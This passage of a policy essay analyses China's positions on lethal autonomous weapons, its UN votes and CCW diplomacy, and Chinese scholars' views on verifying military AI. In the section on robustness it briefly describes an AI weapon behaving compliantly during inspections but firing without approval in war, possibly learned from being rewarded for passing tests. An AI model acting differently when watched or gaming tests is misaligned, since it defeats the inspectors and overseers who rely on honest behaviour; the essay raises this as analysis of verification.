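The ban would cover little. For example, it would not cover a drone sent to hunt radar trucks in an area of 20 square kilometres if an officer could recall it until the last second. The drone could search the area, identify a vehicle as a radar truck and dive into it without human approval.

This is an autonomous weapon by the UN's own description, but it is not one of the weapons China proposed to ban.

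| China's feature | Does the drone have it? |
|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes |
| Autonomy | Yes if nobody intervenes, though China could argue that an officer with a recall button is in control |
| Impossibility of termination | No, because the officer can recall it |
| Indiscriminate effects | No, because it looks only for radar trucks |
| Evolution | No, if engineers fixed its software before launch |

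China proposed to prohibit only systems with all five features, so a manufacturer could make a banned system legal by adding a recall button. Kania considered China's definition very narrow, and *China's position on autonomous weapons* calls it "somewhat narrow". A weapon with all five features would endanger its owner, since it could attack the owner's troops and nobody could stop it. China and the United States would therefore give up very little by accepting the ban.

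The recall button may also give the officer less control than it seems to. Suppose he supervises 50 drones, and each takes ten seconds to reach a target after choosing it. If ten of them choose targets at the same moment, he has one second to check each. If an enemy jams the radio link, he can't recall any of them. A jammed drone still attacks only radar trucks and still doesn't learn, so the ban doesn't cover it even though nobody can stop it.

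China can answer part of this criticism, because its 2022 paper still requires a weapon that escapes the ban to meet the conditions for acceptable systems. People must be able to suspend the weapon, and its owner must be able to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions. The jammed drone would fail the first condition, so it is neither banned nor acceptable, and China did not explain how states should treat such weapons.

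A broad ban could also catch useful defensive weapons. A warship's gun, for example, may have to identify and shoot down an incoming missile within seconds, which need not kill anyone. China wants negotiators to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones, and weapons aimed at people from those aimed at equipment. It also said others could add to its list of five features, and invited more specific tests for autonomy and evolution. A narrow ban is easier to agree on, and states could widen it later.

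These are reasonable arguments for starting small, but the loose rules for acceptable weapons weaken them. Those rules would cover nearly every autonomous weapon that armies want, and each government would decide for itself whether its officer overseeing 50 drones with a button was "always" in control.

### The principles since 2023

In the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, China again asked countries, especially major ones, to be prudent and responsible in researching, developing and using military AI. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave a fuller list of principles in *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), its April 2025 response to a General Assembly request for views on the subject under resolution 79/239.

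The ministry listed five principles: prudence and responsibility, a people-centred approach, "AI for Good", agile governance and multilateralism. Agile governance means rules that keep up with the technology without hindering innovation. Multilateralism here means that as many states as possible should write the rules, with the United Nations in a leading role.

Under the first principle, countries should "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage through AI". Following this would require the United States to give up any plan to find and destroy all of China's nuclear missiles, an attack many Chinese researchers fear. It would also restrict China. But a government that wants a very large lead can deny wanting an absolute one. Fu Wanjuan described the PLA's aim as a "generational gap". An American officer would probably call that an absolute advantage, and Fu might reply that the other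 side could still defend itself.

The ministry wrote that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control", but did not specify which systems are relevant or how much control is enough. The Chinese text, *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, omits the same details, so the omission did not come from translation.

In its clause on testing, the ministry asks countries to promote "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels". Software that picks targets, for example, would need a much harder test than software that orders spare parts. The ministry proposed no common standard or inspectors, so each country would apparently set and mark its own tests. Chinese engineers complain that China lacks common standards for testing military AI, so the government was recommending something it had not fully built. The clause might still help those engineers, who could quote it when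 they ask for test sites and money.

In October 2025 China told a UN committee that it supported a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) "when the conditions are mature". In 2016 it had supported a protocol without that qualification. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) gives one condition, which is that states should first agree on what these weapons are and what the rules would cover. That order makes sense, because a ban has to describe the weapons it covers. However, a state that doesn't want a treaty can prolong an argument about definitions for years.

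A month later, China's *Working paper* (2025) called for the CCW's expert group to make "substantive progress as soon as possible" while balancing military needs with humanitarian concerns. China's arms control white paper of the same month gave military AI a more prominent place in the country's policy, but a white paper creates no obligation to other countries.

In March 2026, China's Defence Ministry said that people must control all relevant weapon systems. The statement is notable mainly because the ministry speaks for the armed forces, whereas diplomats had written most of the earlier texts. The ministry's spokesman used the diplomats' word "relevant" and, like them, did not define it.

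### What China has signed and voted for

China has had several chances to support rules proposed by others. Some came at the REAIM summits on responsible AI in the military domain, where governments meet outside the UN and issue non-binding declarations. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes China's choices at the three summits, and Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* covers the latest in detail. China also voted on AI resolutions in the General Assembly and its First Committee, which handles disarmament. UN records give the 2023 result, and the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the December 2025 results.

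| Date | Text | Support | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | REAIM declaration, The Hague | – | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| 2023 | First Committee resolution on LAWS | 164 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | Abstained | Did not oppose or abstain |
| 2024 | REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | More than 60 countries | Did not sign | Signed |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on LAWS | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining | Abstained | Against |
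| December 2025 | UN resolution on military AI | 167 for, 5 against, 5 abstaining | Did not oppose or abstain | Against |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on AI in nuclear command | 118 for, 9 against, 44 abstaining | Did not oppose | Against |
| February 2026 | REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña | 35 of 85 countries | Did not sign | Did not sign |

At the REAIM summits, China endorsed the first and most general declaration but declined to sign the two that went further. Hiebert describes the 2026 declaration as an attempt to put the earlier ideas into practice. It drew on a report by international experts, which recommended that people remain responsible for a system from design to use and that no AI program ever be able to authorise a nuclear strike. China has itself called for human involvement throughout a weapon's life, and its scholars broadly agree that people should decide on nuclear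 use, so China probably refused to sign for reasons other than these recommendations.

China's 2023 abstention on LAWS is harder to explain by the resolution's text, which mostly asked the UN Secretary-General to collect opinions and write a report. China prefers to discuss these weapons in the CCW, and it may have seen the resolution as the start of a rival process. Any state can block a decision in the CCW, but the General Assembly needs only a majority. The 2025 resolution supported the CCW's work but asked members to complete it "with a view to future negotiations". That wording may have been too close to a promise for China, which was still waiting for conditions to mature. Both resolutions passed without China's support. Support was just as wide in autumn 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

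China treated the other two resolutions of 2025 more favourably than the United States did. The one on nuclear command demanded human control and oversight of the systems leaders use to order a nuclear strike. China was the only one of the Security Council's five permanent members, all nuclear-armed, that did not vote against it.

The contrast between China and the United States owes much to a change in American policy, so China can now appear more willing to accept rules without having changed its own position. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, notes that the United States supported a similar resolution on military AI in 2024. In 2025 it objected that the new one could lead to a "global governance regime" with central control over the technology.

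The longest-running talks are those of the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which spent three years preparing elements of a possible agreement. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a later meeting, according to a United Nations transcript. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaigners accused leading countries of stalling.

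The treaty's members then held a review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November. Many wanted to begin negotiating a binding treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented this. The Americans preferred voluntary rules, while the Russians argued that existing law was sufficient. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker result to Russian opposition.

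The members agreed on a compromise: the expert group will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterward whether it binds them. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not ordered immediate negotiations on a binding text.

China could have blocked both the September report and the November compromise but blocked neither. The compromise closely fits China's own formula, because experts will first work on definitions and scope and leave the question of binding law for later. China also didn't need to object to a treaty mandate while others were objecting. Even if it privately disliked a treaty, it could stay silent and let Russia take the blame. China's behavior if Moscow and Washington ever dropped their objections would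 be much better evidence of what it wants.

### Beijing's reasons

The Foreign Ministry gives two main reasons for its caution. It considers the CCW the most appropriate forum, and it wants rules to balance humanitarian concerns with countries' legitimate military needs. The CCW's practical advantage is that its consensus rule keeps the strongest military powers in the negotiations, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would do little without them. But the rule also lets any member block a treaty it doesn't want.

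Jin Liang, a reporter for the Communist Party newspaper Beijing Daily, has explained more fully why China refused to sign the declaration in A Coruña. In Jin's account, which Geopolitechs translated, China found phrases such as "responsible use" too vague and saw nothing in the declaration to offset the advantage of countries that had started early. It thought the existing framework could lock in Western dominance and limit developing countries' technological independence. It also suspected that some provisions were ideologically biased.

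Jin added that China was catching up quickly in military AI and needed room to research, develop and deploy it without "unreasonable rules". This unusually frank explanation comes from a newspaper reporter and may go further than the government would. It is also hard to reconcile with the complaint about vagueness, since a vague declaration that binds nobody would hardly slow the PLA down. Jin could answer that rivals might later interpret the vague wording and use it against China.

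China's own proposals can also be criticized as vague. Chinese officials have repeated the phrase "prudent and responsible" since 2021, but it is no more precise than "responsible use".

The argument about developing countries is even weaker for LAWS. At least 163 of the UN's 193 members supported the resolutions in 2023, 2025 and 2026, so most developing countries must have voted for them. Brazil, Mexico and Panama evidently didn't think a treaty would keep them weak, since JURIST reports that they were among the seven states that led the call in Geneva for a binding protocol.

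Jin says the American refusal is equally self-interested, because Washington wants to keep its lead, write the rules with its allies and avoid disclosing what its weapons can do. Jin also mentions two obstacles that the countries share: secret programmes are hard to check, and AI changes quickly. Other Chinese scholars have analysed both at length.

Foreign critics see a different motive. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian research centre, judged after the 2021 paper that Beijing wanted to appear responsible. Its *Behind Beijing's proposal to regulate military applications of AI* describes the Chinese paper mainly as an invitation to discuss and perhaps give up weaponized AI. Making such an invitation requires little of China. But governments can find it embarrassing to break promises made in public, and other countries can quote China's words back to it.

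### What the PLA is building

On 13 April 2018, the day the Chinese delegation proposed banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. CNAS reports that the contest would also explore new ideas for combat between intelligent swarms. The two announcements were consistent because the proposed ban did not cover development, but they show why such a ban would have reassured few people.

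More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. Georgetown University researchers whom Hiebert quotes concluded from procurement requests that the PLA was prototyping AI that can pilot unmanned combat vehicles, respond to cyberattacks, track ships, and "identify and strike targets on land, at sea, and in space".

A July 2025 video on state television also shows armed robot dogs in combat drills, and another video shows a computer drawing of an unmanned mothership that would launch drones and missiles from orbit. Neither is good evidence of autonomy. A soldier may have aimed and fired the dogs' weapons by remote control, and the mothership is a concept that nobody has shown to exist.

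China has nonetheless made promises that outsiders can compare with its work on military AI. Its proposed ban would let it keep almost all of these systems. An unmanned vehicle that finds and attacks tanks has the same features as the hypothetical drone, so it would be legal if a person could recall it. The ban would also allow the PLA's new software for planning air strikes, because the software advises people, who then decide.

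Human control is a harder promise to check, because the same weapon could work with or without an officer's approval, depending on a setting that satellite images can't show. A request for software that can "identify and strike" doesn't show whether an officer must approve the strike. If one must, the PLA is keeping the promise at least in form. If the software can fire alone, China would have to argue either that being able to recall the weapon amounts to control or that it isn't one of the "relevant" weapons the promise covers.

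Testing is even harder to observe. The PLA's purchasing records show a preference for prototypes and short timetables, while Xi Jinping has called for rigorous testing under combat conditions. The best sign that China's promise has an effect would be the number of systems that have failed a test and gone back to the laboratory, but nobody outside China knows that number.

Li Chijiang, who led China's delegation in A Coruña, made two further promises. He said that China would stay out of any AI arms race and "maintain policy transparency" as it advanced intelligentization. A breach of the first promise would be almost impossible to prove, because any government in an arms race can say that it is only modernizing its forces. But if the PLA buys 10,000 attack drones, Taiwan and the United States have to plan for them, whatever China's reason.

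China's conduct matches its words least on transparency. The PLA remains vague about intelligentized war, and China tightened its rules on military information online in 2025. Li could reply that he promised transparency about policy, not about weapons or plans, and China does set out its policy in white papers and UN statements. But that policy is too general for a worried neighbour to know when a Chinese drone may fire.

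The United States would also do badly in such a comparison. In a January 2026 memo described by Hiebert, the Pentagon ordered officials to remove bureaucratic barriers to military AI and said it expected AI agents to help with everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution". A month later it designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after Anthropic refused to license its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons until it could be sure the weapons wouldn't hit civilians or friendly troops. Beijing can fairly say that its main rival is not waiting for rules. This gives China a reason to hurry and makes its calls for human control very useful in diplomacy.

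### Concern, rivalry or hedging?

There is good evidence that some Chinese officials really are worried. Some shared their fears privately with a visitor, Gregory Allen, in 2018, and they had less to gain from that than from speaking at the UN. Chinese engineers and PLA Daily also warn the PLA's own officers about the risks, and Beijing has little reason to deceive those officers.

People who worry about military AI do not necessarily support a treaty, though. A general may think that a badly tested drone swarm could start a war, and also that China would lose a war without swarms. He would want better testing, which China can do alone, but he might oppose any rule that allowed only the Americans to have swarms.

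China's proposals would also help it in its rivalry with the United States. A rule against absolute advantage would most constrain the country that is ahead, and for most of this period Chinese authors thought it was the United States. Jin's complaint about early starters reflects the same interest. This doesn't prove bad faith, because a country can sincerely believe in a rule that happens to help it.

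China's votes on autonomous weapons suggest that its main aim is not to constrain or embarrass Washington. In December 2025 it abstained on a General Assembly resolution in favour of rules on these weapons, which 164 states supported and the United States, Russia and North Korea opposed. Because such resolutions are not binding, China could have voted in favour and won an easy propaganda victory. It presumably feared that the resolution might lead to something that would bind China too.

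Hedging explains China's position better. A government that hedges supports rules in general but avoids commitments that would rule out a weapon it might need. This would account for the ban limited to use, the five features, the wait for mature conditions and the abstentions. Kania wrote of "strategic ambiguity" in 2018, and Hiebert still finds China's position ambiguous.

Invented numbers can illustrate why hedging might appeal to Beijing. Suppose China thinks it is equally likely to lead or trail the United States in autonomous weapons in ten years. In either case, a binding ban would prevent accidents, a benefit worth 3 to China. China would gain another 10 from holding back a stronger rival if it trailed, but would lose 10 if it led.

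| China's choice | If it later trails | If it later leads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a ban now | 13 | −7 | 3 |
| Wait, and accept only if it trails | 13 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Wait, when the leader always refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting looks better to China than signing now, because it could accept the ban if it fell behind and refuse if it got ahead. The United States can reason the same way. Once one country is clearly ahead, it would lose 7 by accepting a ban, so it refuses. There is then no ban, and both countries get 0 instead of an average of 3. If the two governments think roughly this way, the best time for an agreement is while neither is sure of winning, but each makes missing that chance more likely by hedging.

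One weakness of hedging as an explanation is that it fits almost anything a cautious government might do. Another is that it treats China as a single actor. The Foreign Ministry's arms control department writes the UN papers, while the armed forces run the swarm contests and buy the drones. The diplomats may sincerely want limits that the officers hope will never apply to them, and the leadership may see no need yet to choose between the two positions.

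The drafting in 2027 and 2028 could force China to choose, because negotiators will have to decide whether the new rules cover weapons like the recallable drone. If China accepts a definition that covers them, along with a common standard for how long an officer must have to check a target, it will limit weapons the PLA appears to want. If it insists that a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban will apply only to machines that nobody is likely to build.

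## Why do Chinese scholars think binding rules are hard to reach?

Many Chinese scholars want rules for military AI, but few expect binding ones soon. They blame vague definitions, distrust between strong and weak countries, the weapons' military value and the difficulty of checking software. A promise to stop machines from launching nuclear weapons looks much easier to reach than a limit on software that picks battlefield targets, although outsiders would struggle to check either.

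### Temptation and blame

In 2020, Long Kun and Xu Nengwu named four problems in controlling autonomous weapons: unclear concepts, political obstacles, military temptation and accountability. They later urged nuclear powers to keep AI out of nuclear command.

China's own proposals show the problem with definitions. China defines lethal autonomous weapons so narrowly that a recall button is enough to exclude a drone.

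Even governments that say they want limits on military AI can be tempted to abandon them. Zhu Rongsheng (2021) of Tsinghua CISS cites Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, in *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨*, on the challenges of military AI. Work said that the United States would not let machines make lethal decisions, but would have to reconsider if its rivals were more willing to do so. He had China and Russia particularly in mind, though a Chinese general could make the same argument about the United States.

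Smaller countries also feel pressure to adopt military AI. At the first REAIM summit, in 2023, the head of Amnesty International argued that war is dirty and called for early, strict arms control. The Dutch general Onno Eichelsheim agreed that war is dirty but said the Netherlands would have to adopt military AI if its opponents were speeding up. Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi (2023) describe this exchange in *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向*, a paper on trends in AI security governance, and conclude that advanced countries have little desire to be the first to give up AI weapons.

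Accountability is difficult because many people help make and use an autonomous weapon. Suppose a drone hits a school bus. One company built the drone, another wrote its software, an army unit supplied the training images and a lieutenant launched it. Each can plausibly blame the others. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants a ban to cover researchers, engineers, manufacturers and suppliers as well as governments. That would close some gaps but also give many more people a reason to oppose the treaty.

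Long and Xu advised China both to shape the talks and to prepare for their failure. This is prudent for one country but can be harmful if every country does it. Better defences and testing would threaten nobody, whereas stockpiling autonomous weapons would convince other governments that China expected the talks to fail.

### Three routes to a rule

Zhu Rongsheng and three co-authors compare the main ways people hope to restrain military AI in *International Security Challenges and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhu, Feng, Chen et al., 2023). They expect no single one to prevail in the short term.

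Some experts want the major powers to adapt the methods of earlier arms control. A state could begin alone, as the United States did when it gave up offensive biological weapons in 1969. Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer, whom the article cites, suggest a treaty limiting intelligent weapons, a non-binding code of conduct based on humanitarian law, or a deal among the main powers on one kind of weapon. Governments could pursue all three at once. But Washington and Moscow built their nuclear agreements over decades, and AI changes much faster than missiles did.

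Another proposal in this tradition would favour defensive weapons, which negotiators could define by short range, little ammunition and limited autonomy. A robot gun that guards an airfield and has a range of only two kilometres is poorly suited to an invasion, but an army could load it on a truck and drive it across a border.

Campaigners prefer a complete ban. Seven non-governmental organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in October 2012, and it grew to 151 organisations in 63 countries. Several of its founders had helped win the treaties against landmines and cluster bombs, and they hoped to repeat that success.

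Zhu and his co-authors think landmines are a poor precedent for regulating autonomous weapons. States still argue about what makes a weapon autonomous, while the meaning of "landmine" is clear. Autonomous weapons also promise far greater military advantages than landmines. And campaigners against mines could show photographs of people who had lost their legs, but in 2023 there was no clear evidence of a humanitarian disaster caused by autonomous weapons.

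Public opinion doesn't offset these differences, because opposition to lethal autonomous weapons was below average in China and the United States, the two countries whose agreement would matter most. In a 2021 Ipsos survey cited by Zhu and Su, 61 per cent of respondents across 28 countries opposed these weapons, compared with 42 per cent in China and 55 per cent in the United States.

Zhu, Feng and colleagues also warn, less convincingly, that a complete ban would hold back civilian AI. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) describes how states have tried to restrict submarines and poison gas without restricting civilian engines or chemistry. A treaty could likewise forbid a weapon without forbidding the image-recognition software inside it.

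The remaining route relies on the people who develop the technology. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company helped the Pentagon analyse drone video, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Engineers elsewhere might refuse similar work, and armed forces might adopt ethical rules to win them over. But Zhu and his co-authors expect nationalism and money to divide the engineers. Jeff Bezos, then head of Amazon, warned that the United States would be in trouble if its big technology companies all refused to work with the Pentagon. Companies must also be free to refuse, and a Chinese company would probably find it much harder to refuse the PLA in public.

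These routes can support one another, since a code of conduct might prepare the way for a treaty. The forecast has held up so far. More than three years later, members of the CCW agreed to draft an instrument but put off deciding whether it would be binding.

Zhu and his co-authors want the leading AI powers to agree on restraint before the competition gets worse. They add that if AI weapons become more reliable, leaders will be more confident about using them, and the race may speed up. Better testing could therefore prevent accidents but also remove one of the doubts that now slow deployment.

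### The quarrel over "human control"

Delegates in Geneva argued for years, without progress, over the difference between automated and autonomous weapons. "Human control" was a more productive subject, partly because the phrase was vague enough for everyone to use. *致命性自主武器全球治理中“人类控制”的联盟政治* (Zhu Rongsheng, Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Su Shi, 2023) examines the subsequent coalition politics around the phrase, drawing on 21 interviews with delegates and notes from six rounds of meetings.

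Some Chinese scholars found two opposing coalitions in the debate over autonomous weapons. The United States led one of them and at first preferred the phrase "human judgement", saying that no single standard of judgement fits all situations. The crew of a warship under missile attack may have only seconds to judge, while an officer planning a raid may have days. Britain, Australia, Canada and Japan joined the United States in a common paper in 2021, and South Korea joined them in 2022. These countries favour voluntary good practices, such as supervising a weapon from development to use and training its operators. They argue that fully autonomous lethal weapons don't yet exist and that better technology will reduce the remaining risks.

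The other coalition began in 2021 with Costa Rica, Panama, Peru, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay, which were frustrated by the slow pace of the much larger Non-Aligned Movement. By December 2022 it had 13 members, including Argentina, Kazakhstan and Nigeria. The members want a binding ban on developing and using lethal autonomous weapons, and clear legal rules to ensure that people can predict, rely on and explain what an autonomous weapon does.

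Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su give three reasons for the split:

- **Ability to build the weapons:** rich countries expect AI to make their strikes faster and save soldiers' lives, which matters more as their populations shrink. Countries that can't catch up have more to gain from a treaty that holds the leaders back.
- **Resources for negotiating:** the talks require lawyers, engineers and money. Some poor countries send one official or an intern, and campaign groups advise some of their delegations. These groups usually want a ban.
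- **Experience of weapons tests:** the United States, Britain and France tested nuclear weapons in the South Pacific, and Russia said it had tested more than 200 weapons in Syria. Poorer countries fear that others will test autonomous weapons on them too.

The interviews make this account more convincing than one based only on official papers, but it divides states too neatly. The 164 states that backed the UN resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2025 can't all have been technologically weak. Some poor countries also have little interest in the subject. In 2017 a diplomat from a developing country told the researchers that it was not a priority for many states. A lack of money may lead some governments to join the campaigners and others to stay out of the debate.

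China belongs to neither coalition. Like the United States, it wants to keep highly autonomous weapons that people supervise, but like the group of thirteen, it has supported a legal ban in principle. This position could make China a useful mediator or let it avoid choosing between them.

The three authors thought a new protocol was possible but doubted that it would impose strict human control. They saw a warning in the ban on blinding lasers, which succeeded but is so narrow that a state may still use a powerful laser against a satellite. They also worried that fast combat would weaken any promise of human control.

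Distrust between China and the West also makes binding rules harder to reach. Zhu and Su examined three bodies that write general principles for AI: the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the G20 and the Global Partnership on AI. China and Russia took part only in the G20's principles, while the United States and its partners were central to all three. These bodies deal mainly with civilian AI, but the pattern helps explain why Beijing may see a Western proposal on military AI as another initiative it didn't help to found.

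Zhu and Su also noticed that diplomats were beginning to regulate how armies behave instead of which weapons they own. They suggest that nobody could define which equipment to restrict, and that strong countries may want to secure their lead before accepting limits on it. Countries that define "responsible" behaviour early may gain influence over later rules. Zhu and Su are suspicious of this change, but rules about behaviour may be easier to check.

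### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

Ding and Jiang put more weight on verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. They argue that a country can calm rivals who exaggerate the threat if it shows that its intentions are defensive and lets them see or check its weapons, but AI makes both harder.

Chinese scholars say it is hard to tell whether an AI system is meant for attack or defence, because nobody fully understands how it reaches its decisions and many systems can do both. A drone can watch a border or bomb a base. Missile defence software could also help a country launch its own missiles on warning of an attack.

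Part of this argument rests on a confusion between a machine's reasoning and a government's plans. If a neural network is opaque, it may be hard to tell why a drone chose a target, but neighbours can still learn a good deal about why a country bought 5,000 drones from their range, number and location.

Ding and Jiang argue more persuasively that military AI is hard to inspect. Nuclear inspectors can count silos and visit factories, but military software can be stored in an ordinary data centre alongside civilian software. Developers can change it within weeks, so an inspection report may soon be out of date. Even inspectors with full access might not understand the training data or the model's many numerical settings.

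Limits on autonomous weapons are hard to verify because software can be changed much faster than missiles can be built. Suppose a treaty allows a country 1,000 missiles and inspectors visit every three months. If the country secretly builds ten missiles a month, it will be 30 missiles, or 3 per cent, over the limit by the next visit. Now suppose the treaty allows 1,000 drones, provided that each waits for an officer's approval before firing. On the evening the inspectors leave, the country could send all 1,000 drones new software that lets them fire without approval, then restore the old software on the morning the inspectors return.

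Ding and Jiang also think private companies make control harder. Governments, or institutions that depended on them, developed nuclear weapons, whereas companies such as Nvidia and OpenAI lead in AI. Companies compete to produce more and cut costs, which spreads the technology. Agreement and enforcement are more difficult with so many participants, and Ding and Jiang cite research showing that arms control works better with fewer.

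That research supports their point only in part, because CNAS counts the countries that must cooperate, not their companies. Governments sign treaties and can then bind their companies by law, as they already do with chemical manufacturers under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Companies still make inspection harder because there are more places to inspect, and they can sell the technology to countries outside the agreement.

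### Does robustness help a weapon hide?

One of Ding and Jiang's arguments about verification seems wrong. They write that many AI systems are designed to work robustly in complex conditions, and that this may lead the systems to hide their real intentions and abilities in an adversarial environment, making them harder for inspectors to assess.

Their own footnote defines robustness differently, as a system's resistance to varied situations or hostile pressure, particularly its ability to keep the right goals and apply its skills in new settings. A robust system should behave much the same during an inspection as it does elsewhere. Suppose two programs each recognise 95 of 100 tanks in a test, but in heavy rain the robust one recognises 93 and the fragile one 60. An inspector can learn much more from the test about the robust program.

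A deceptive system behaves differently when someone is checking it. Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. A weapon could similarly wait for an officer's approval during an inspection but fire without it in a war. Its owner could program it to do this, or its AI model might learn to do so if developers rewarded it for passing tests.

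A similar but more reasonable claim is that protecting a weapon against an enemy can also obstruct inspectors. If a weapon rejects unfamiliar commands and encrypts its software, an inspector will face the same barriers as a hacker, though those barriers don't give the weapon hidden intentions.

If officials shared this confusion, they might treat a rival's work on robustness as preparation for cheating, even though more robust weapons would make accidents less likely for both sides.

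### Rules that Ding and Jiang still want

Ding and Jiang still see a point in rules. They want states to classify military AI by type and risk, and to avoid immature technology that could do serious harm, an idea they take from China's 2021 position paper. They would keep fully autonomous systems out of nuclear forces and have a person check and approve every critical decision. They also want China and the United States to promise to test weapons strictly in every situation where they might be used.

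To improve transparency, they recommend international research on how to understand and control AI models. They would also have companies help draft the rules, with clear technical standards and reviews to limit the spread of sensitive technology.

Their own account of verification makes most of these promises hard to check:

| Proposal | Possible example | What another country could check |
|---|---|---|
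| Graded management | Strict rules for targeting software and light ones for ordering spare parts | The published grades, but not whether the army follows them |
| Strict testing | Trials in fog and under jamming | Shared results or a trial with foreign observers, until the next software update |
| Limits on nuclear autonomy | A person must approve every launch | Very little |
| Transparency | Joint research on why models make mistakes | The research, but not the secret models |

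A promise can be useful even if nobody checks it. A country that expects rushed AI systems to harm its own forces has its own reason to keep a promise to test them. It has less reason to keep a promise that gives up an advantage, such as not letting drones fire on their own when the enemy jams their radios.

Ding and Jiang also give American readers a reason for suspicion. They want China to lead international institutions and gain more influence over their rules, to restrain Washington's use of AI to seek "absolute military advantage" and hegemony. Since they also call for stronger Chinese AI forces, Washington would want to know what it would get in return for accepting such limits.

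### Grave risks, obvious and obscure

In *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism"), Qi Haotian (2025) uses two properties of a risk to explain why countries compete over some uses of AI and cooperate over others. The first is the risk's level, meaning how much harm it could do. The second is its recognisability, meaning how likely people are to identify it.

Coding errors and data leaks are fairly recognisable, because tests and audits can find many of them early. Risks are harder to recognise when they come from a system's long use or its interaction with its surroundings and other machines. Qi combines the two properties to get four kinds of relations between countries:

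| | Higher risk | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Easier to recognise** | Regulation and prevention: rivals cooperate to avoid disaster | Joint development: countries cooperate for mutual gain |
| **Harder to recognise** | Race and confrontation: each fears the other's intentions and mistakes | Cautious separation: countries limit contact and protect their own technology |

His example of joint development is a digital factory project between China and Germany. He puts AI's growing electricity use under cautious separation, because it doesn't directly threaten national security and countries mostly deal with it alone.

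Qi places nuclear weapons under regulation and prevention. Governments understand what could happen if a machine launched a missile by mistake, so even those that distrust each other have a reason to cooperate. Qi mentions hotlines and notices of AI incidents as possible measures. He places autonomous weapons, AI cyberattacks and command decisions under race and confrontation. These can also cause disaster, but their failures may emerge only when many systems interact in combat. Each side then doubts the other's intentions and competence, and prefers to strengthen its own forces.

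The scheme explains why the Chinese and American presidents could endorse human control of nuclear weapons in 2024 without agreeing on drones. But Qi chose his cases because they were typical of the four kinds, so they illustrate his theory but do little to test it. Countries may also race to build targeting software simply because it helps them win battles, in which case they would keep racing even if they fully understood the risk.

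Qi's categories are also too broad for nuclear command. A machine that can launch a missile alone is obviously dangerous, but an error that passes through several programs before reaching a president may be very hard to notice. Qi lists decision aids and linked systems among the less recognisable risks. By his reasoning, governments should find it easy to agree that a person must order a launch, but much harder to agree on the software that advises that person.

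The risks of battlefield targeting can be divided in the same way. Engineers can measure how often a program mistakes a bus for a tank, so countries could share methods for that test. But engineers can't easily predict what will happen when 200 drones meet an enemy who keeps changing tactics. Qi accepts that better technology and more data can make a risk easier to recognise, which could move countries from confrontation towards prevention.

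He also expects trouble when countries rate a risk differently. In his example, the United States stresses keeping autonomous weapons under control, while Russia stresses the advantage they could bring and its right to make its own decisions about them. A rule that one country considers a safety measure may then look to the other like an attempt to disarm it.

### Can rules work without inspectors?

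People who want limited rules can take some encouragement from history. CNAS reviewed arms control attempts from ancient times to the present and found that several worked without formal inspections. After an 1899 declaration, most states gave up bullets that expand inside the body. The 1925 protocol against poison gas also had no inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union held back from anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs without even a formal agreement.

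Fear of retaliation often restrained states more than law did. Early in the Second World War, Hitler held back from bombing British cities because he expected Britain to respond in kind. Germany used poison gas extensively in that war, but never against a power that could use gas in return. CNAS concludes that an agreement's legal status has little or no effect on its success. If so, binding rules may matter less than one might infer from the long argument over them in Geneva.

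Countries still need some way to see what their rivals do. For AI, CNAS considers four:

- **Inspecting the software:** foreign inspectors could examine a weapon's code, but its owner could change the code after they left, and they might learn how to defeat it.
- **Limiting visible features:** states could ban all small armed drones, including those with simple software. Cold War treaties similarly banned or limited whole classes of missiles, because it was hard to check which ones carried nuclear warheads.
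- **Regulating behaviour:** states could require unmanned ships to keep a certain distance from other vessels. Anyone with radar could see a violation without reading the code.
- **Restricting chips:** a few companies and countries control key steps in making advanced chips, so states might be able to limit the hardware for some military uses.

China would probably object most to limits on chips, because the United States already uses such controls against it. Rules about behaviour look more promising, and they avoid much of the problem Ding and Jiang raise, because a foreign navy can see a drone boat come too close without understanding its neural network. But the boat's owner could change its software overnight, so a record of compliance doesn't guarantee that the boat will keep complying.

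CNAS's criteria also show why the same method won't work for every use of AI:

| Question | Nuclear launch | Battlefield targeting |
|---|---|---|
| How much would a military give up? | Probably little, since few leaders want a machine to decide | A great deal, if software finds targets faster than people do |
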